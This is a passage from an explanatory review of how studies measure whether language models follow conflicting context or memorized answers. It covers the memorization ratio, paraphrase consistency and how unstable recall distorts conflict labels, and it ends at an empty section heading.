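# Unstable memorized answers in studies of how language models handle conflicting context

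## How experiments tell context-following from memory-following

A large language model can answer many factual questions from a prompt that contains only the question. Asked for the capital of Poland, it will usually answer Warsaw, because the two names appeared together many times in its training text, and training left traces of that link in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers call what a model can produce from its weights alone its parametric knowledge. If the prompt also includes the false statement that the capital of Poland is London, the model has two candidate answers, one from training and one from the prompt, and it is not obvious which it will give.

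When the prompt contradicts what a model has memorized, it is not obvious which the model should follow. Many systems look up documents and paste them into the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation), and often the model should follow the document. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives a football example: a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final has Argentina as the men's world champions, and only text in the prompt can supply the news that Spain beat them. In other cases the text is false, perhaps because an attacker planted it, and the user is better off if the model ignores it. Since 2021, researchers have tried to measure which source models follow, and when.

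### The experiment step by step

The experiment begins by giving the model the question alone. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named this task closed-book question answering, after exams taken without notes. They trained the T5 model further on questions and answers with no supporting documents, so it had to answer new questions from its weights. A model's output under these conditions is its closed-book answer. It becomes the memory answer once a study records it as what the model remembers.

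Next the researchers need a text that gives a different answer, the context answer. They can edit an existing passage, have a language model write a new one, or find a real document. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had ChatGPT write it. In their example, the model under test names Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind and adds some background. The researchers replace his name with Jeff Dean's and instruct ChatGPT to make up evidence for the new claim. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, instead looked for mistakes in the models' own answers. One model answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, and they showed it a real passage that identified the disease as cholera.

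A context-memory conflict occurs when the answer in the context contradicts the model's answer from memory. Not every question produces one, so researchers have to filter their questions. Kortukov and colleagues removed the questions that a model had answered correctly closed-book (without a document), since a true document would agree with those answers. They then used a natural language inference model, a classifier that judges whether one text implies another, to remove answers that the passage did not contradict, such as answers that were too broad. Of the 12,836 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into a search engine, 6,916 remained for Llama2-7B and 4,996 for the stronger Mixtral-8x7B. A conflict exists only relative to a particular model, so each model ends up with its own set of test questions.

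The researchers then ask the question again with the text in the prompt. Kortukov and colleagues write *f(q)* for the model's answer to question *q* alone and *f(q, c)* for its answer when the prompt also includes context *c*. They label the output context-following if *f(q, c)* matches the context answer and memory-following if it matches the memory answer. A large share of outputs can match neither. With real documents, Llama2-7B moved to the correct answer in 77.0% of cases on average, kept its old answer in 1.6%, and gave a different wrong answer in 21.3%.

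It can be hard to tell whether two answers match. The strictest method, exact match, compares the two strings after removing trivial differences such as capital letters. When Roberts and colleagues inspected 150 answers that this method had marked wrong, they judged only 62% to be wrong. The others included a correct answer that gave the actress Kate Mulgrew's full name, and acceptable answers that were missing from the dataset's list. Kortukov and colleagues therefore used a trained model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Xie and colleagues instead made the second question multiple choice, with the memory answer, the counter-answer and "Uncertain" as the options. This makes the label unambiguous, but the second question then differs from the first in its format as well as in the added text.

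### Longpre and colleagues and the memorization ratio

Most of this work follows the template set by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They studied the question-answering systems of the time, in which a retriever finds a passage and a second model, the reader, produces an answer from it. Their main reader was a T5 model that they fine-tuned on Natural Questions, so "memory" in their study includes what the reader learned during fine-tuning as well as before it.

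The researchers used SpaCy, a language-processing program, to keep only the questions whose answer was a named entity (a person, date, number, organization or location). Each remaining item is a triple *(q, a, c)* of question, answer and passage. They turned it into *(q, a′, c′)* by replacing every mention of *a* in the passage with another entity *a′*. For example, one question asks whom the United States fought in World War I. Replacing Germany with Taiwan produces a passage that reports that the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917.

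The replacement can be chosen in several ways. Corpus substitution, used for the main results, draws an entity of the same type from other answers in the dataset. In a passage about who guards the gates of heaven, for example, it replaces Saint Peter with the fashion designer Mary Quant. Type-swap substitution picks an entity of a different type, such as the United Nations. Popularity substitution picks an entity with a chosen level of Wikipedia traffic. Alias substitution uses another name for the same entity, such as Simon Peter, and so creates no conflict. Even with alias substitution, the reader model gave an answer matching neither name at least 15% of the time, although some of those answers were other variants of the correct name.

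Editing passages by machine lowers their quality somewhat. The researchers graded samples by hand and found 84% of the corpus-substituted passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. When they read the passages to answer the question, they arrived at the inserted answer for 82% of the altered passages and the original answer for 91% of the unaltered ones.

To measure reliance on memory, Longpre and colleagues kept the examples that the reader had answered correctly with the original passage, then ran it on the altered version. They recorded the fraction of outputs that gave the original answer, *p*ₒ, the fraction that gave the substitute, *p*ₛ, and the fraction that gave anything else. The memorization ratio is

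*M*ᵣ = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ).

Suppose that out of 100 altered passages, a reader gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times. The ratio is 20/70, or about 0.29. A reader that gave the original twice, the substitute five times and something else 93 times would have the same ratio. The ratio covers only the cases where the reader gave one of the two expected answers, so it should be reported with the size of the "other" category.

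That category was fairly large. The reader trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, although the passage plainly supported it. A reader trained on news questions gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases. On questions like those in the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the number of parameters increased about a hundredfold. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the "other" outputs from corpus substitution. Nearly half were invented answers that appeared nowhere in the passage, but a fifth were variants of one of the two expected answers, such as "the astros" for the Houston Astros, that exact match had missed.

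The filter does not establish that a model has memorized an answer, because the model has the original passage in front of it when it answers. It can copy "Germany" from that passage without remembering the fact. If it then copies "Taiwan" from the altered passage, the ratio counts this as context overriding memory, even though there was no memory to override. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the model may never have known the original answer to some questions with a very low ratio, and that the ratio cannot separate these questions from the rest. Longpre and colleagues found a ratio of 29.5% on training questions and 1.5% on development questions whose answers never occurred in training. The lower figure may reflect careful reading, missing knowledge, or both.

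Later researchers computed the same ratio from different inputs. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions for a reader trained with several passages per question. Xie and colleagues computed the ratio from multiple-choice answers, using the models' closed-book answers as the memory. They found that models tended to keep their memorized answers when the text was a passage with a swapped name, but readily followed the text when it was a coherent invented passage. Kortukov and colleagues, who reported the plain share of retained answers, compared their figures of 0.4% to 3.4% for Llama2-7B with the 20% and 75% from 2021. I would not read much into the size of that gap.

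The two studies used different models and passages, and they also selected questions differently. Longpre and colleagues kept questions that the reader model had answered correctly, while Kortukov and colleagues kept those that the model had answered wrongly.

### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, divides conflicts between a model's sources into three types, a division that most later papers adopt. Its example is the question of which team has won the most football World Cups. In a context-memory conflict, the model's memory favours Brazil but a retrieved page names Italy. In an inter-context conflict, one supplied document names Germany and another names Brazil, regardless of what the model remembers. In an intra-memory conflict, the model has no document and answers Brazil to one phrasing of the question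 and Argentina to another, so the disagreement is within its own parametric knowledge.

Xu and colleagues trace intra-memory conflict to inconsistent training data, randomness in how a model picks its words, and knowledge editing, which alters a single fact in a trained model. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines it more narrowly, as conflict caused by contradictory versions of a fact in the training data. Her group estimates it with semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. The two definitions don't always cover the same cases, since a model may give inconsistent answers about a fact because it was rare in the training data, even if every mention of it agreed.

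Researchers have mostly studied these conflicts separately. In 2024 Xu and colleagues listed the interplay between intra-memory conflict and the other two kinds as unexplored, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies of intra-memory conflict, but many of context-memory conflict. Yet a context-memory experiment has to start from the model's memorized answer, and a model with intra-memory conflict has no single memorized answer.

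### Two shortcuts for fixing the memory answer

Many studies determine the model's memorized answer by asking once. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) give the model an unfinished sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and treat whatever it generates as its parametric knowledge. They use greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so that sampling adds no randomness. They then put a false statement before the same sentence, using three replacements to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and label the new output parametric, contextual or not defined. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) also treats the model's response without the conflicting passage as the parametric one. It then compares the probabilities of that response and the context answer. This comparison always selects one of the two,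 even when the model would have written something else if generating freely.

The other shortcut is to skip the closed-book question and assume that the model knows the correct answer. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired each country with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts like the Poland-and-London example. They counted Warsaw as the memorized answer because it is Poland's capital. Fouilhé and colleagues kept this rule when they repeated the work on 31 models in 2026. They measured how often each model recalled the facts when the prompt contained no false statement, which shows where knowledge is missing overall, but they still used the correct answer to label each output.

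The shortcuts can yield different memorized answers for the same model. When Xie and colleagues asked ChatGPT who produced the film *The Cardinal*, it answered Martin Ransohoff, but the correct answer is Otto Preminger. They recorded Ransohoff as the memorized answer, reasoning that wrong answers are stored in the weights too. A study that treated the correct answer as the memorized one would have recorded Preminger.

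The shortcuts all assume that a model has one stable answer to record. Greedy decoding does not guarantee this. It makes a model repeat its answer to an identical prompt, but the model's most probable continuations of "What is the capital of Poland?" and "Poland's capital is" may still disagree. Recall stability is how often a model gives the same closed-book answer across equivalent wordings, prompts, languages or repeated runs. Neither a single closed-book answer nor an answer key shows how stable a model's recall is.

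The assumption is at least plausible for capitals. Yu and colleagues chose them because each question has a unique memorized answer, and their models gave one of the two expected cities at least 80% of the time. But they measured this with the false statement already in the prompt. If a model repeats "London" when asked for Poland's capital, that doesn't show it would have recalled Warsaw without the false statement.

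Some researchers have checked whether a model's memorized answers are stable. Xie and colleagues showed each model the supporting passage it had written and asked the question again. On one dataset, the answer changed in 2.3% of cases for the most stable model and 16.6% for the least stable. They suggested that the model might find several answers equally plausible in these cases, and they dropped those questions. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, set a stricter condition from the start. They count something as a model's belief only if the model takes the same side under every variation of the prompt and rejects the alternatives.

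## How much answers from memory vary

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced ParaRel, an early test of how stable a model's recalled answers are, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They studied BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which fill in a blank in a sentence. A consistent model should name the same television network whether the sentence reads "Homeland premiered on" or "Homeland originally aired on".

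ParaRel contains 328 sentence templates for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. Elazar and colleagues collected templates from two older resources and from Wikipedia, wrote more themselves, and had two other experts correct the list. Graduate students checked 156 pairs of supposed paraphrases and agreed with the label in 95.5% of cases. To measure consistency, the researchers used only the 31 relations with a single right answer per subject, because two different answers about, for example, a country's neighbours may both be right. They also made the model choose from a fixed list of possible answers. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which revised ParaRel, kept both restrictions.

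The consistency score is the share of template pairs that produce the same answer. With *n* templates there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose a model is given nine templates about one person's birthplace and answers Amsterdam six times and Luxembourg three times. Of the 36 pairs, 15 agree on Amsterdam and 3 on Luxembourg, so the score is 50%.

BERT-large, the most consistent model, gave matching answers for 61.1% of pairs. It answered 48.1% of facts correctly with the standard template, 65.7% with at least one template, and 29.5% with every template. Consistency was 92% for capitals but 44% for ownership. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick built their conflict experiment on capitals, an unusually stable kind of fact. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reports considerably lower consistency outside English.

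High consistency does not imply knowledge. A program that always gives the most common answer for a relation scores 100% for consistency, and BERT-large wrongly gave Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues show.

### Writing paraphrases and checking them

If a paraphrase changes what a question asks, a different answer isn't evidence of unstable recall. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore filtered their paraphrases in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each question following a hint, such as to reorder the clauses or adopt a polite tone, and discarded rewrites that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether each remaining rewrite asked for exactly the same information. Finally, a natural language inference model had to find that the original and the rewrite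 implied each other. Checking both directions helps catch rewrites that have lost a detail, such as a date.

Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic filters on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 96.9% of pairs from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers.

The few faulty paraphrases that pass screening matter most for strong models. Faghih and colleagues measure a mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the answer to the original wording is graded differently from the majority of answers across wordings. When they added GPT-5 as a second judge of the GSM8K paraphrases, the screening's agreement with human judgments rose to about 97.7%. GPT-3.5's mismatch rate barely changed, from 12.7% to 12.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, so some of GPT-4.1-mini's apparent instability probably came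 from faulty paraphrases.

Strict filtering also has a drawback, because the safest paraphrase is a near copy. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several models as paraphrasers. Qwen3-8B preserved the meaning 98.7% of the time but scored only 0.48 for diversity, while Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 for diversity but preserved the meaning only 64.7% of the time. Studies will therefore tend to underestimate instability if they use near copies and overestimate it if they use loose paraphrases.

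### Decoding, grouping and counting

Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding, which gives one answer per wording. Researchers can instead sample several answers to each wording, which also shows how the model spreads its probability over possible answers. A model may give the same answer to every wording under deterministic decoding while assigning another answer almost as much probability.

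Researchers must then decide which answers count as the same. Elazar and colleagues, for example, did not count a city and its country as contradictory birthplaces. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, had a language model judge whether two answers were equivalent.

Faghih and colleagues grouped factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Four language models graded each answer, and at least three had to agree. Besides the mismatch rate, the researchers counted how many sets of paraphrases had answers with at least two different grades. They also counted how many questions a model got right on at least one wording, and how many it got right on every wording.

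### Stable averages, unstable answers

The study covered 13 models and four datasets: SimpleQA, GSM8K, the harder mathematics set MATH-500, and TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. Paraphrasing the questions usually changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. But mismatch rates reached 23%, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting grades. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both on the original wordings and by majority vote across wordings, but the two grades differed on 23.1% of questions.

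Average accuracy doesn't show how much individual answers vary, because gains and losses cancel. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original wordings and 38.4% by majority vote. The majority vote was wrong on 11.3% of the questions that the model had first answered correctly, and right on 7.2% of the rest. The second group was larger, so the losses and gains each came to about 4% of all questions.

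These are the SimpleQA results for seven of the models that Faghih and colleagues tested, in percent:

| Model | Right on original wording | Right on at least one wording | Right on all wordings | Mismatch rate | Sets with conflicting grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 49.2 | 25.0 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 31.0 | 7.6 | 19.1 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 | 22.5 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 18.0 |
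| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.1 | 21.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 15.0 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 15.7 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

The last column seems to compare the paraphrases only with one another. Figures in the paper's appendix imply that including the original wording would raise GPT-4.1's rate from 29.7% to about 39%.

Llama-3.1 8B declined to answer 95.9% of the original questions, so its apparent stability, the highest in the table, is hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini's low mismatch rate is also hard to interpret. It answered 79.9% of the questions incorrectly, and two different wrong answers get the same grade, so a model that named a different wrong person for every wording would have a mismatch rate of zero.

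The three grades therefore understate how often answers disagree. For the mathematics sets, Faghih and colleagues also counted each wrong number as a separate answer. On MATH-500, this raised the chance that two random wordings of a question got different answers from 11% to 45% for Llama-3 8B, and from 3% to 5% for GPT-4.1, which made far fewer mistakes. They give no such count for SimpleQA, and the three grades alone cannot show whether a wrong answer would stay the same if the question were reworded. This matters for conflict studies like that of Kortukov and colleagues, in which every memory answer is wrong.

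Grades can also overstate how much a model's answers vary. If a model gives a wrong name once and declines to answer the next time, its two grades differ even though it gave only one answer. GPT-3.5 declined to answer 54.4% of the original SimpleQA questions, so part of its high mismatch rate may come from changes in whether it answers rather than in what it recalls.

On average across the four datasets, larger Qwen-3 models were more consistent, and so were models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. On SimpleQA, however, reasoning raised the mismatch rate for four of the six Qwen-3 models, including the largest, whose rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%.

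### Right on one wording, right on all

GPT-4.1 answered 49.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly on at least one wording and 25.0% correctly on every wording. Faghih and colleagues call this difference the reliability gap. They treat the higher figure as an estimate of what the model knows in some form, and the lower one as what it can be relied on to produce. Of the questions GPT-4.1 did not answer correctly as originally worded, it answered 20.4% correctly on at least one other wording.

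They count the higher figure as knowledge because a free-text answer is hard to guess. If a model had learned only that the capital of France is a city, it would have thousands of possible answers. This reasoning is weaker when there are few plausible answers. If a model has narrowed a date to ten equally likely years and guesses independently for each of eight wordings of the question, it has a 57% chance of being right at least once.

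The gap also tends to grow with the number of wordings, because the model becomes more likely to answer at least one correctly and less likely to answer all of them correctly. A single faulty paraphrase can remove a question from the "all wordings" group. Gaps from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used similar numbers of paraphrases and checked them about equally well.

### Prompt format and repeated runs

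Changes that leave the wording almost untouched can also alter an answer. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) studied six methods for deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. One method uses the probability of the model's answer, and another uses the confidence the model reports when asked. The researchers varied the prompts by inserting spaces, adding typos, shuffling the answer options or putting one solved example before the question.

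They then checked whether the model gave the same answer before and after each prompt change, using only the questions that a method had classed as known both times. With the probability method, Mistral-7B gave the same answer 99% of the time after extra spaces and 97% after typos, but only 66% after shuffled options and 68% after an added example. Adding the example had barely changed which questions the method classed as known. A study could thus confirm that a model "knows" the answer to a question and still record an answer that would change with a different prompt.

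The methods also disagreed with one another. For Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, two of them agreed on only 7% of questions. Some of that disagreement arose because the methods differed in how readily they rejected a question, and the automatic procedure for setting cut-offs sometimes chose values so extreme that a method accepted or rejected nearly everything. Open questions have no options to shuffle, so these figures do not carry over directly to free recall. They do apply to conflict studies that list the candidate answers, such as the one by Xie and colleagues.

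Running the same prompt several times tests less than rewording it. Wu and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question, then another 30 with an irrelevant sentence before the question. For example, they added a sentence saying that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They compared three signs that an answer is correct: agreement across repeated runs, agreement across paraphrases, and similarity between the answers with and without the added sentence.

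On SimpleQA, averaged over 16 models, agreement across repeated runs ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 79% of the time, compared with 77% for paraphrases and 82% for the added sentence, where chance would be 50%. The methods differed more in overconfidence. Agreement across repeated runs can overstate accuracy because a model can repeat the same wrong answer. Scores from repeated runs differed from actual accuracy by an average of 39 percentage points, compared with 41 for paraphrases and 17 for the added sentence.

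A conflict study can still use a wrong answer as the memory answer if the model gives it under every wording and format. Thirty identical runs of one prompt do not establish this, because they do not vary the wording or format.

### Results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3

Newer models' answers vary less, though the studies that include these models measure different things. Yu, Wu and colleagues trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause errors, and tested each model only on questions it had first answered correctly. Across three datasets and two versions of the paraphraser, a single paraphrase made GPT-5 fail on 4.5% to 9.9% of questions, and at least one of five paraphrases made it fail on 11.9% to 26.0%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the ranges were 30% to 48% with one paraphrase and 71% to 87% with five. Ordinary rewording should cause fewer failures, since these paraphrases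 were designed to cause errors. A language model also judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and one mistaken judgement among five can make a stable answer count as a failure.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite result. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight answers to each question. They compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's text with more natural rephrasings and found no significant effect of phrasing in any of 104 statistical tests.

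Those tests compared whole distributions of scores. If one rephrasing makes a model fail to recall one fact and another makes it recall a different fact, both answers change but the distribution can stay the same. GPT-4.1's SimpleQA results show this kind of cancellation. The null result means that neither style of question was harder overall, but it doesn't show how many individual answers changed.

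### Why recall varies

A model may change its answer because it never learned the fact and guesses differently when the wording changes. BERT-large, for example, attributed iCloud to Microsoft, Google and Sony in three wordings, and never to Apple. For facts that it got wrong on every template, its answers agreed on 48.1% of pairs, compared with 65.2% for facts that it got right at least once. So even guesses can be fairly consistent, at least when a model chooses from a fixed list.

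A model's answer may also depend on the wording of the prompt if its training text supports two answers. Elazar and colleagues found RoBERTa less consistent than BERT and suspected a similar cause. Wikipedia made up most of BERT's training text but only a small part of RoBERTa's, and the additional text may have contradicted some of Wikipedia's facts. The researchers did not test this explanation.

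In other cases the model has stored the right answer, but a particular question fails to bring it out. Calderon and colleagues tried to separate such failures from missing knowledge. They gave each model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and counted a fact as stored if the model usually completed the passage correctly or gave the correct answer to a question placed after it. They counted the fact as known only if the model usually answered four questions correctly, with two wordings in each direction. The questions in one direction ask where Oasis played their first gig, and those in the other ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

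By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. Reasoning reduced that share to 11% or 12%. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but it recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. The passage could also have helped a model work out an answer it had not stored, although the researchers selected facts they considered hard to guess.

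Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a much smaller hint with 16 open models. When a model answered wrongly, they supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. For answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Supplying a random first token lowered accuracy.

Their results point to both competition and failed retrieval. In about two-fifths of the errors by Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, a token that could begin the right answer was already among the model's likely choices, but the model picked another. This is consistent with competition between answers, although a shared first token does not prove that the model had stored the whole answer. In the remaining errors, the right beginning was not among the likely choices, but supplying it still corrected 40% of them for the 8B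 model and 45% for the 70B model.

The hint also gives away information, so a model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris without remembering it. To check for this, Sok and colleagues compared the right first token with a wrong one that suited the same type of question and to which the model had assigned about the same probability. Four models continued more confidently from the right token on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the corrected errors therefore seem to involve stored answers, but the preference is too small to show which ones.

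## How unstable recall produces wrong labels

In *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) show that LLaMA2-7B names Mark Lowry in reply to three wordings of the question of who sings the Christmas song "Mary, Did You Know?" and Brandy Clark in reply to a fourth. A conflict study that used the fourth wording would record Brandy Clark as the memory answer. If the researchers then added a passage naming a third singer, and the model ignored it and answered Mark Lowry, the model would be relying on memory. But the study would not count the answer as memory-following, because it matches neither Brandy Clark nor the singer in the passage. If the passage named Mark Lowry, the same answer would count as context-following, although the model might have given it without the passage.

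How often this happens depends on how much a model's answers vary and how often the text determines the output. The following calculation uses invented numbers to give a sense of the size of the error.

### A calculation with four possible answers

Let *q*(*a*) be the chance that a model gives answer *a* when it sees only the question, phrased in one of many equivalent ways, chosen at random. Let *L* be the chance that the supplied text determines the output, in which case the model gives the context answer. Otherwise the text has no effect, and the model draws a fresh answer from *q*.

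The researchers ask once without the text and record the memory answer, then ask again with the text. To earn the label memory-following, the output must escape the text's influence, which has chance 1 − *L*, and the fresh draw must also match the recorded answer. Two draws both produce answer *a* with chance *q*(*a*)², so they agree on some answer with chance *S*, the sum of these squares. If the text states an answer that the model never gives by itself, the expected shares are:

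- context-following: *L*
- memory-following: (1 − *L*) × *S*
- neither: (1 − *L*) × (1 − *S*)

Suppose a model has four possible answers in memory, with chances 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the text decides half of its outputs. Then *S* = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42. The outputs are 50% context-following, 21% memory-following and 29% neither, so the memorization ratio is 0.21/0.71, or about 0.30. Under the same conditions, a model with one stable answer has *S* = 1, so its outputs split evenly between context and memory and its ratio is 0.50. Both models answer from memory half the time, but more than half of the unstable model's memory-based outputs are labeled "neither".

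For a single question, the result depends heavily on which answer the researchers recorded. They will see the 60% answer again in 30% of outputs, but each of the 10% answers in only 5%. Asking many times and recording the most common answer raises the ratio to 0.375, which is still too low because the model gives one of its other answers 40% of the time.

The error is largest when the model is guessing. With ten equally likely dates, *S* is 0.1 and the ratio falls to 0.09, which suggests that the model almost always follows the text, even though the text decides only half the outputs. A similar error can occur when researchers treat the correct answer as the memory answer but the model never learned it. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors in their test, even with no false statement in the prompt.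 These models were therefore very unlikely to give the "memorized" author under conflict, regardless of how they used the text.

### Context answers that the model might have given anyway

The calculation changes if the text states one of the model's own answers. Suppose it states the 20% answer, and the researchers kept the question because the model first gave one of the other three. The model can now give the context answer either because the text determines the output (50%) or because it ignores the text and draws that answer from memory (half of 20%, or 10%). The context-following share is therefore 60%, and one in six of the answers with that label comes from memory.

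The memory-following share also changes, because the recorded answer cannot be the 20% one. It is the 60% answer with probability 0.75 and each of the 10% answers with probability 0.125, so a fresh draw matches it with probability 0.75 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.475. Half of that is 23.75%, which leaves 16.25% of outputs that match neither answer.

| Case (*L* = 0.5 throughout) | Context-following | Memory-following | Neither | Memorization ratio |
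|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stable answer | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Four answers, text states a fifth | 50% | 21% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Four answers, text states the 20% one | 60% | 23.75% | 16.25% | 0.28 |

To guard against this overlap, Li and colleagues asked each question in seven wordings and discarded the question if the model gave the intended context answer to any of them. This catches common answers but can miss rare ones. If the wordings act like independent draws, the check would miss an answer the model gives 20% of the time in about a fifth of cases, and an answer it gives 10% of the time in almost half.

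### Why equal reliance on context can look unequal

Researchers often use these scores to compare models, but unstable recall can reverse the ranking. In the first two rows of the table, the text determines exactly half of the outputs, yet the ratio for the unstable model implies 70%. A stable model with 60% of its outputs determined by the text has a ratio of 0.40, so it looks less faithful to the text than the unstable model, even though the text determines only 50% of the unstable model's outputs.

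Real models differ enough in stability for this to matter. In Faghih and colleagues' MATH-500 results, the chance that two wordings of a question get different answers (1 − *S*) was 45% for Llama-3 8B and 5% for GPT-4.1. If a contradicting text determined half of each model's outputs, these rates would give ratios of 0.35 and 0.49. Conflict studies don't usually use mathematics problems, so this only indicates how far apart two models can be.

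The same effect may explain part of the well-known result that larger models stick to memorized answers more often, since larger models also recall more. In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, unaided recall across six kinds of fact rose from 13% for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to 53% for the 12-billion-parameter one. Memory-following also rose with size, but more consistently for some kinds of fact than for others. Its rank correlation with size was about 0.8 for athletes' sports, book authors, company headquarters and company founders, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, the two kinds of fact that all but the smallest models could already recall. We would expect this pattern if some of the size effect came from better recall, though the kinds of fact also differ in other ways.

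The calculation assumes that *L* is independent of stability. Whether a text overrides an unstable memorized answer more easily is a separate empirical question. If it does, a low ratio for an unstable model partly reflects a real difference in the text's effect, but the ratio alone can't show how much. Li and colleagues likewise warn that comparing models by how often they give the memorized answer may be unfair, because the models differ in how strongly they remember the tested facts.

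### What forced choice does with the other answers

A large "neither" share at least lets the reader see that something is wrong. Studies that make the model choose between the memory answer and the context answer have no such share. In the example with a 50% context share, 29% of outputs matched neither answer, and forced choice would turn each of these into one of the two. If the model picks the memory answer whenever its own is missing from the list, the ratio is 0.50. If it picks the context answer instead, the ratio is 0.21, and if it picks at random, about 0.36. The same model with the same value of *L* can therefore score anywhere between 0.21 and 0.50, depending on what it does when its preferred answer is unavailable.

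Adding "Uncertain" as a third option helps only if models use it, and they differ widely in this. Li and colleagues showed six models a one-sentence statement of a false answer and offered the memory answer, the context answer and "Uncertain". These are three of the results on Natural Questions, in percent:

| Model | Memory answer | Context answer | "Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 2.0 |
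| Claude 3.5 | 2.0 | 56.4 | 41.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.2 | 92.8 | 0.0 |

Claude 3.5 gave the memory answer least often, but it also accepted the text's answer far less often than LLaMA2-7B. Counting only memory answers would therefore make Claude 3.5 look the most faithful to the text. LLaMA2-7B never chose "Uncertain", so the results cannot show whether it would have given some other answer to any of these questions. "Uncertain" is also ambiguous, because a model might choose it when it has little confidence in either option or when it has a different answer that is not on the list.

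Some evidence supports forced choice. Li and colleagues cite a check by Xie and colleagues in which short free answers agreed with multiple-choice answers 92% of the time for LLaMA2-7B, 94% for ChatGPT and 96% for GPT-4. Fouilhé and colleagues labelled outputs both by reading the generated text and by comparing the probabilities of the two candidate cities, and the results were highly correlated. But most of their work was on capitals, where a model has few other answers for a forced choice to exclude.

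In ordinary testing, a model can prefer an option for its phrasing as well as its content. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), small models failed several multiple-choice questions that they had answered correctly in open form. Rewording only the correct option raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by about 8% for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 14% for models with 3 and 8 billion. The researchers used whichever rewording scored highest, so an arbitrary one would have a smaller effect. On Natural Questions, Li and colleagues limited this problem by creating the context answer from the memory answer, changing only the key name, number or date.

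### Selecting questions that the model got wrong

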